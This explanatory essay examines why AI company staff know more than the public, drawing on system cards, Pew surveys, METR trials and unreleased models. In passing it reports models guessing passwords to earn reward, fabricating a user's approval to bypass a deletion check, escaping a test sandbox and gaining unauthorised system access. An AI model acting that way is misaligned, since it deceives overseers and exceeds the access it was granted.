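# The Gap Between What AI Companies Know and What the Public Understands, and the Role of Technical Staff in Public Communication

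## What people inside AI companies can know that outsiders cannot

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known; Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China also train large models. Their technical staff, the researchers and engineers who train, test, secure and study the models, work with systems the public has not seen. They also read test results and incident reports that the company may publish months later, in shortened form, or never. Legislators, journalists, academics and users depend on what the companies choose to publish or must disclose under recent laws in California and the European Union.

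Much of what insiders try to tell the public concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the rest concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Outsiders can study alignment to some extent by testing released models, but they have almost no view into the companies' research departments, where recursive self-improvement would take place.

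### One model from training to release

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, shows where the difference in knowledge arises. Anthropic released a successor in November, but the company's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes in detail, over more than 200 pages, how one model reached the public. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its abilities, test results and safeguards.

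Training starts with pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous quantity of text and other material and gradually learns its patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts. Staff know which data went in, how large the model is and what it cost. Anthropic gives the public a paragraph describing a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models. When the company released the previous version, Fable 5, in June, the AI newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* listed the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Outsiders cannot fill these gaps by building a copy, because developing a leading model costs hundreds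 of millions of dollars.

Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and strengthens whatever scored well. Reviewing transcripts early in this phase, Anthropic's staff noticed that some practice tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password. The scoring favoured attempts that got in by guessing common passwords. Staff built a separate test and found that all of the company's production models, including the new one, tried to guess credentials in every trial. They removed the faulty tasks from later training runs. People outside the company could not observe these events, but they could read about them on the day the model was released.

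Staff also save copies of the model at different points during training and keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that they can measure what it could do unrestricted. General users never receive that version. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for some, including METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Such evaluators see more than the public but much less than the staff. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that a short test period leaves time only for basic methods that uncover obvious weaknesses. The company may also keep changing the model in the last weeks before release, so that the version the evaluators tested differs from the one released.

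Anthropic's staff were already using Fable 5.1 before its release. Using a model inside the company that made it, for example to write code or do AI research, is called internal deployment. Automated monitoring of that use found that in rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, the model worked around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model gave it a made-up quotation from the user.

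Internal use of this kind is common. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the companies apparently used before releasing them, and adds that a model may stay internal for its whole life. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic disclosed one such model in August 2026. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that companies increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. When *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) appeared, it was unclear to outsiders whether companies tested internal models as thoroughly as the ones they sold.

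*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that models used only inside a company still matter to the public, because if a company's best system speeds up its research, that system helps determine what the public gets next, and when. The argument depends on how much the system speeds up research, which outsiders cannot readily measure. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release, though these are forecasts from a small sample.

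At release, Anthropic offered the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which anyone can use and which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1, which relaxes some of those blocks and is available only to vetted people and organisations. It also published a system card. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, access to many of its internal message channels and asked it to compare them with a draft of the card's alignment chapter. Mythos 5 rated the draft accurate but selective. Staff had grouped one incident from outside testing with two related observations, and the draft covered those two only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe them and thought them less concerning than the incident it had reported. This was not an independent audit, because the company's own model reviewed the company's own document, but it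 revealed a specific omission and the reason for it, which outsiders rarely see.

Sometimes a company itself decides what only insiders can read. In its February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, Anthropic cut passages that could help someone misuse the model or that would reveal commercially sensitive information, but its technical employees could read the full text. The company followed the same policy in an April risk report.

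Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but they are slow to do so. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the models in 12,668 academic papers with the best available at the time of testing. The median paper used a model almost one generation behind, a gap of 10.45 points on an index that combines many tests into one score. Most papers do not give their testing dates, so the gap depends on assumptions about those dates, and it ranged from 3.83 to 14.84 points across the assumptions tried. Some of the lag in public knowledge therefore comes from universities and journals rather than company secrecy.

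Bengio and colleagues conclude that the public and policymakers have only limited knowledge of how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded, evaluated and deployed, especially when the systems are deployed internally. They also state that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, and that developers know what safety problems arose during development but leave much of this undisclosed. They acknowledge that some developers are highly transparent and that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding information. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers, so they had a chance to dispute the finding, though their participation does not amount to endorsement.

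### Facts, experience and judgements

People who speak from inside an AI company may be sharing facts, experience or judgement. The facts are things that anyone with access to the records could check, such as test scores, incidents and training plans. The experience is the feel for a system that comes from working with it all day. The judgement includes forecasts and estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Listeners easily confuse the three because the same person may offer all of them in one interview.

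Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses is a factual claim that outsiders have to take on trust. An auditor with the logs could confirm or correct it, and could also ask what criteria the monitoring software used to count these cases.

Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created the coding tool Claude Code, described Fable 5 as "the biggest step up I've felt in our models" since the previous November, in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This judgment comes from experience, so no log would show whether it is right, and Cherny works for the company that sells the model. But an outside programmer can use Fable 5 on similar work and find out whether it feels the same. Insiders often get this experience first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports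 that, before release, the company's engineers used the new model to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

Elon Musk, whose company trains the Grok models, told an audience in Riyadh in 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. This figure is a judgement that Musk may have based partly on information outsiders have not seen, but the public could read every file in every AI company and still not know whether 10% or 20% is more accurate.

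In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and concluded that the risk of the model automating research and development was very low. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer show how capable it was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. Those people had used the model, so their opinion is worth having, but a reader who takes it for a measurement will trust it too much.

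It is useful to separate facts, experience and judgements because outsiders gain access to each in a different way. A law or an auditor can make a company disclose a fact. More people gain the experience when they get to use the same tools. For a judgement, an insider can at most explain the reasons and let others compare past forecasts with what happened.

People inside an AI company do not always know even the facts available to them, since a record can sit on the company's servers for months before any employee reads it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recalls that on 30 July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked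 whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents.

### What the builders do not know either

AI companies share some of the public's ignorance. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people outside the field are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work. He gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. Nobody writes the functions of a language model, and Amodei quotes Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the general design, the data and the training method, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Staff can inspect every one of those numbers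 and still be unable to say why the model chose one word over another.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model do, and they have had some success. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million "features", or patterns of activity that match recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model called Claude 3 Sonnet. They could also follow some chains of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Dallas, which triggers one for Texas, which leads to Austin. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the researchers had mapped only a small fraction.

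Axios reported in June 2025 that no AI company disputed that developers do not fully understand how their models work. It quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the year before, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." The companies answered that people can trust a technology without fully understanding it. This is partly right, because staff can learn a great deal about how a model behaves by running it thousands of times, much as doctors used effective drugs long before anyone could explain how they worked. But tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that nobody can give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

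Outsiders can learn something about a model before its makers do, as happened with Fable 5.1. An outside partner was testing the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and found that in one of thousands of trials the model had exploited a flaw to read files outside it. The partner then searched older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but acknowledged that outside evaluators had caught it and that its own tests had not.

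A disclosure rule cannot make companies share an explanation that does not exist, but insiders can tell the public how far their understanding goes. Amodei's remark about surprised outsiders suggests that many people assume it goes much further than it does.

### Why a gap can arise

When insiders know something the public does not, any of several causes may explain it, and more than one may apply.

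- Companies test and use a model before they release it, and OpenAI reported spending six months on such work with GPT-4.
- Training data, methods and research plans are trade secrets that a rival could copy.
- A precise description of a model's weakness or dangerous ability could help an attacker.
- Employment contracts, confidentiality duties and agreements with partners can stop people from describing what they have seen.
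- Executives and communications staff control what the company announces, when and in what words, and they have a product to sell.
- The material is technically difficult, and few readers of a 200-page system card can judge what a score on an unfamiliar test implies.
- People have unequal access to the tools, so that someone who has tried only a free chatbot may be judging AI by a much weaker system than the one a company engineer uses every day.

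## Surveys, free chatbots and professional tools

Secrecy explains only part of the gap between AI insiders and the public. The companies sell many of their best tools to anyone who pays, and much AI research is free to read. Yet pollsters find that people who work on AI expect much more good from it than others do, and programmers who use it all day often seem to be describing a different technology from the one casual users know.

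### The Pew surveys

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, put many of the same questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares their answers. The adults belonged to a panel that Pew recruits by random sampling of home addresses, and Pew weighted their answers to match the population.

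Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so Pew compiled its own list of people who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. These ranged from NeurIPS, a major research conference, to trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit in New York. The list came to 8,377 people who appeared to live in the United States, and about 12% of them completed the survey. Pew could not weight their answers because there are no reliable figures on the whole profession, and it warns that the percentages describe only the experts who replied. If enthusiasts were more willing to answer, the survey overstates expert optimism.

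Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. The two groups differed most on work and the economy.

| Pew's 2024 surveys | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Expect a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
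| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Expect a positive effect on the news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Expect a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Are highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Have little or no confidence that US companies will develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

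Majorities of both groups also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate too much.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, reprints Pew's results for ten areas of life. Its summary presents harm to elections and to personal relationships as almost the only points on which the two groups agree. This overstates the disagreement, because the ten areas leave out most of the questions on which Pew found agreement, such as bias, false information and regulation.

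Other figures changed as people repeated them. In its chapter highlights, Stanford HAI reports that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The body of the chapter gives the experts' median forecast as 18%, which makes the gap about eight points instead of 70. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* compared the 10% of Americans who felt more excited than concerned about AI with the 56% of experts who expected it to have a positive impact, but the two groups were answering different questions. When Pew asked both groups about excitement in 2024, the figures were 11% and 47%, a gap that is still large but ten points smaller than the article's.

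### Optimism and knowledge

Pew's own results give reasons to doubt that these numbers measure how much the public has yet to learn, an assumption that science communication researchers call the deficit model.

Among both experts and the public, 73% expected AI to leave fewer jobs for cashiers, and about 60% expected the same for journalists. The experts were no more optimistic about the number of jobs in those occupations, but they were far more likely to think that AI would improve how people do their jobs. A researcher may be thinking of the hours AI will save, while a cashier may be thinking of the wages lost with those hours. People who agree on what AI will do can still disagree on whether it is good, and more information about AI would not settle that disagreement.

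The experts also disagreed among themselves, with 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expecting a positive effect on the country. All of them had published or presented at AI conferences, so a lack of basic knowledge about AI is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap.

Some of Pew's questions come closer to testing knowledge. Among the experts, 79% thought that people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, while only 27% of adults reported doing so. Pew did not measure actual use, but the public's figure is probably too low, because people may not notice the AI in navigation apps, recommendations and search results. Experts were also more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and to think that AI could already drive people around better than professional drivers (51% against 19%).

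A forecast with a date and a definition makes a better test, because events will eventually show who was closer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts of when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate record of predictions) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. On this question, the public does seem to expect slower progress than people who follow the subject closely. But the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, so people evidently don't need a job in AI to take rapid progress seriously.

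### Experts and company staff

Pew's experts also do not represent the people inside AI companies well. Two-thirds of them worked at colleges or universities, 40% were students, and only 21% worked for a private company or business, a category that would include a bank that builds its own fraud detector. McClain and colleagues do not report how many respondents worked for a company that trains the most capable models. Answers to some questions differed by employer. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. It would therefore be wrong to quote the 56% as the opinion of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

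Few surveys treat AI company staff as a separate group. One exception is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which asked AI company employees, AI policy researchers, academic economists, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the American economy. The sample of company employees was small, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, gives a combined total of 52 industry and policy experts, so fewer than 52 were company employees.

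### More users, no more optimism

In the 2024 fieldwork, a third of US adults had ever used a chatbot, compared with 98% of the experts. Many more adults had used one by February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots, although a change in the question's wording makes the comparison inexact. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one. These results give little support to the idea, reasonable in 2024, that the public would warm to AI once more people had tried it.

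Two-thirds of people under 30 used chatbots, against 23% of those aged 65 and over, yet 48% of the younger group expected AI to harm society, against 35% of the older group. People who had heard a lot about AI were somewhat more likely to be positive than people who had heard a little (20% against 13%), but about equally likely to be negative (39% against 41%). Familiarity seems to replace uncertainty with both positive and negative opinions. A one-time survey cannot show what changed anyone's mind, and this one took place before an Anthropic researcher's public resignation later in the year put warnings about human extinction into the national news.

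Chatbot use is also a poor indicator of what a person has seen AI do. The most common use was searching for information. A little under half of adults used ChatGPT, and about one in ten or fewer used Claude, the model behind one of the main professional coding tools.

### Free chatbots and coding agents

Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team who later led AI work at Tesla, argued in April 2026 that this difference in use explains much of the disagreement. Axios' *The three realities of AI* quotes the opening of his post on X: "There is a growing gap in understanding of AI capability."

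Karpathy started with the products people had tried. Many had used the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and still judged AI by it. They shared its mistakes, including videos of OpenAI's voice mode failing to work out that someone going to a car wash should drive there, because the car has to be there too. Programmers, meanwhile, were paying for coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. An ordinary chatbot gives the user an answer to act on, whereas a coding agent can open files, run commands, read the error messages and try again. Karpathy described Codex working for an hour to restructure an entire code base. He thought both groups were describing their products accurately, since the free voice product did fail at silly questions and the paid agent did finish work that would take a person days.

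Karpathy thought that paying more would not be enough to close this gap. Someone who pays $200 a month for the best subscription and uses it for search, advice and writing help will notice much less improvement than a programmer will, because the models have improved most in programming, mathematics and research. He gave two reasons for this uneven improvement, one about training and one about money.

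The reason related to training is that reinforcement learning, which depends on scoring the model's attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer by itself.

Suppose the task is to write a small program that turns dates typed in different styles into one standard format. A programmer has already written tests for it. "3 March 2026" must come out as 2026-03-03, and the program must reject 31 February. Training might then go as follows:

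1. The model writes 100 different versions of the program.
2. A computer runs every version against the tests, which takes seconds, and finds that 12 of them pass.
3. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the kinds of steps that led to those 12 versions become more likely.
4. The model moves on to the next task, and the process repeats across a very large number of tasks without anyone having to read the programs.

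Now suppose the task is a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died. The model can write 100 versions of that as well, but no test can show which ones are good. Software can check the length, the spelling and the colleague's name, but a letter could pass all three checks and still be cold. The company can pay people to rate the letters, or train a second model to predict their ratings. But human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and sensible readers disagree about letters. A model trained on quick ratings may also learn what pleases a stranger at first glance, which is not quite what the grieving colleague needs. Because the score carries less information about quality, the same amount of training tends to produce less improvement.

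Automatic checks have faults too. A program can pass an incomplete set of tests and then fail on a date that nobody thought to include. Scoring can also favour the wrong behaviour, as it did in Anthropic practice tasks that rewarded a model for guessing passwords. The explanation accounts for fast progress in coding, but it does not imply that the code is always good.

The financial reason is simpler. Businesses pay well for software work, so the companies assign more people to improving their models at it than at tasks that bring in less money, such as writing condolence letters.

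If Karpathy is right, technical staff at AI companies would have an unusual view of AI even if their employers published everything, because they are programmers who use the latest agents for the kind of work where agents have improved most. This is also a reason to be cautious about their conclusions, since someone who watches a model do a week's programming in an afternoon may expect it to do the same in nursing or law, where a computer usually cannot check the answer. Karpathy based his post on his own experience and on what he saw other people write, and he called the heavy users the group most prone to "AI psychosis".

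### Do heavy users judge better?

Experience ought to improve judgement, and some evidence suggests that it does. An Anthropic report from March 2026, cited by Axios, found that experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. Selection may explain some of this, since people who get good results are more likely to keep using the tools. The finding also concerns skill in using a tool, which is different from knowing how much the tool helps.

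In a randomised trial, the research organisation METR tested whether programmers know how much AI helps them (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average they had worked on their project for five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

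The researchers defined the effect of AI as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time with AI forbidden, minus one. A result of −0.20 would mean that tasks took 20% less time with AI. The researchers adjusted the estimate for how hard the programmers expected each task to be.

The tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

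People outside the study did no better, even when offered up to $50 for an accurate prediction. Given a description of the study, economists expected tasks to take 39% less time and machine-learning specialists expected 38% less. Some of those specialists worked at leading AI companies, so at least a few insiders made the same mistake.

A likely reason for the error is that the programmers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. Watching code appear on the screen may also feel faster than typing it, even when checking and correcting it uses up the time saved. Bad record-keeping is a less likely explanation, because the programmers logged their hours task by task.

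The trial was limited to 16 people who knew their projects extremely well, fewer than half of whom had used Cursor before, and the models they used are now long out of date. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply to other kinds of work or to later models. The plausible slowdown ranged from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been slight. METR (2025) later said its researchers considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" the more robust finding, because even the lowest plausible slowdown was far from what the programmers believed. They thought about putting that finding in the title of their main chart, but kept the slowdown there, with details about who took part, because they had measured it and did not want to bend the result towards their own expectations about AI.

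METR tried again in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones. The plausible range for each estimate included no effect. The larger problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

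The people and tasks missing from the data were therefore likely the ones AI helped most. METR concluded that programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year before, but that its figures were only very weak evidence of how much faster. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, noticed people online citing the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR had not claimed.

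By 2026 heavy users were probably right that AI made them faster, so the 2025 result does not show that a programmer who praises AI today is mistaken. But METR still warned that programmers' own reports of very large gains can be quite unreliable. The same caution applies to staff at AI companies, who also have to guess how long their work would have taken without the model. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff members about whether Opus 4.6 could replace junior researchers relied on similar judgement.

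### What more access could change

If the tools people use shape what they believe, it matters who has the better ones. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported in 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and that just over 50 million of them, or roughly one in 18, paid. Fewer still run coding agents. OpenAI lets partners and selected organisations try a new model before ordinary subscribers, and its own staff have access even earlier. Axios adds that frontier users have spent hundreds of hours on trial and error with systems that change every few weeks, experience that a training course can't easily supply.

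Wider access would help people whose picture of AI is out of date. Someone who gave up on a free chatbot in 2025 could watch a current agent build a working website in one sitting and better understand why programmers are excited. Public and company money is already going into teaching people to use AI. The US Labor Department published a national AI literacy framework in February 2026, and in June OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped raise $500 million for retraining workers.

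But many people do not want the AI tools on offer. Pew found that half of American adults never use a chatbot, and six in ten of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason. Fewer than a third gave not knowing how, and about seven in ten thought it unlikely that they would start within a year. Axios suggests a different obstacle, which is that most people do not know what to do with the best AI even where it is free. Non-users can already use a chatbot without paying, so a cheaper subscription would probably change little. People who do not program would also have no code base to restructure with a free subscription to Claude Code.

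Other people have tried the tools, or understand them well enough, and still object. Axios calls them resisters, as distinct from doubters, who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots. It does not estimate how many resisters there are, but Pew's finding that young adults use AI heavily and have gloomy expectations suggests that the group is not tiny. Better access might turn a doubter into an enthusiast or a resister, so a company that pays for public training to win support should expect both outcomes.

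Even people with access to every AI product on sale lack some of the experience that AI company staff have. Axios, in an article contrasting an office manager who uses AI to polish emails with an Anthropic employee who works with it all day, points out that staff at the big AI companies use new models weeks before the public sees them. They also see early training results for later models months ahead.

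## Models the public cannot use

Anthropic's staff began using the model Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company published a description of its abilities on 7 April but never put it on general sale. Outsiders cannot get such a model by paying for a better subscription, so they have to judge it by what the company or its employees disclose. In 2026, those disclosures ranged from a 244-page technical document to conversations between unnamed staff and a reporter.

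### Claude Mythos Preview

Before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which it had not done with any earlier model. Testing then showed that Mythos Preview was much better at computer security than its predecessors. It could find "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers, and could write working attacks on them by itself. The same skills can help people repair software or break into it, so Anthropic decided to give the model only to a small number of partners.

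Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's terms limited them to security work. The company set aside up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Some government organisations also tested the model.

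Everyone else got the system card, Anthropic's first for a model it was not making generally available. Anthropic was fairly frank in it, and readers could learn a good deal, but they could check very little. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but it was less confident than it had been with any earlier model that this one could not dramatically speed up AI research. As with Opus 4.6, many of the most objective tests had become too easy to be informative, so staff relied partly on colleagues' impressions. Anthropic also reported that its models had, in rare cases, done things they were clearly not allowed to do, and it called the industry's progress towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms "alarming".

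Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, did not require it to hold back Mythos Preview. The policy therefore does not guarantee that the company will make the same choice next time.

The public got something similar on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Fable 5 automatically passes risky requests, such as those about hacking or dangerous biology, to a weaker model. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as one configuration of a new model, rather than Mythos Preview with safeguards added, so most people never had the chance to try Mythos Preview, which had caused the alarm in April.

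### What a delay of 105 days can hide

Fable 5 was released in June, 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began in February. For the first 42 days, outsiders had no system card for Mythos Preview, and the company's latest risk report covered nothing stronger than the older Claude Opus 4.6. For the remaining 63 days, outsiders could read about the model, but few could use it.

The ARC-AGI-3 test gives a rough idea of how much can change in that time. It places a model in simple games without explaining the rules or the goal, which the model has to discover by trying things. Scores depend on how efficiently the model plays compared with human testers, so a score of 50% is not the same as solving half the games. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the best AI systems scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).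 Two of the leading models that spring, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

The scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and Anthropic's Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% on the same setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

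Suppose a legislator's adviser follows AI carefully but always learns of each development 105 days late. The table compares the best score on each of three dates with the best score the adviser would know about then.

| Date in 2026 | Best score on that date | Best score 105 days earlier | Points the adviser is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 7.78% | under 1% (26 March) | about 7 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | under 1% (21 May) | about 62 |
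| 17 November | 70.3% | 30.16% (4 August) | about 40 |

In early July the adviser would have been only slightly out of date. Eight weeks later, with the same habits, the adviser would have told the legislator that AI could barely play these games, just as a model came out that played them well. How much a delay matters depends on how fast the models are improving, and people who see them late will have trouble noticing when progress speeds up.

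The example uses public models' scores, because Anthropic's staff may have known much more or much less about Mythos Preview in February than a gap of 7 or 62 points suggests. The example also covers only one narrow skill. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most work.

Scores are comparable only if the test setup stays the same. In the standard setup, every company's model gets the same simple interface and has to write down anything it needs to remember. A second setup, introduced with GPT-6 Astra, lets the model keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compress long histories. Astra scored 99.9% on this second setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many outlets, including TNW, had compared that score with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 scored on the standard setup. Readers of those articles had up-to-date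 information but misjudged the size of the improvement.

### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Companies can show a mathematical proof without giving anyone access to the model that found it. Mathematicians can check the steps, and so can a computer if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. This makes mathematics an unusually good subject for a company that wants to convince people of the abilities of a model they cannot use.

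The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that certain zeros of a particular function (points where it equals zero) all lie on one line. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. The model failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

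On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, more than 250,000 pages long, which he had found by working with Claude. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that Alpöge had published millions of lines of Lean code but not yet a written paper. Outsiders could therefore check the proof by computer, but they did not yet have a version that a person could reasonably read, and they could not use the research model behind it.

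Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but added, "I just could not live if I waited even longer", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). He had evidently been holding the news back, so the timing of the public's learning about one of the most important results in mathematics depended partly on how long one employee could bear to keep quiet.

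OpenAI was quicker to talk about its own unreleased model. On 8 September it announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid motion can break down even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) disclosed that the company had been training the underlying model since 28 August, that it was still training it, and that the model was "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it shared this because it was important to inform the world about the pace of progress.

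Astra had come out only on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had begun training the stronger model six days earlier. Anyone who tried Astra that week and thought it was the best AI in existence was already mistaken, but could not have known this without the Navier–Stokes announcement.

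OpenAI also said that a group of about 10,000 copies of the model, working as agents that could exchange messages, found the proof in roughly 88 hours. Staff chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising, gave them an earlier result to build on and passed useful ideas between groups. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that executives told reporters on a call that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars". Even when a model of this strength goes on sale, an ordinary customer using one chat window is unlikely to get the same result.

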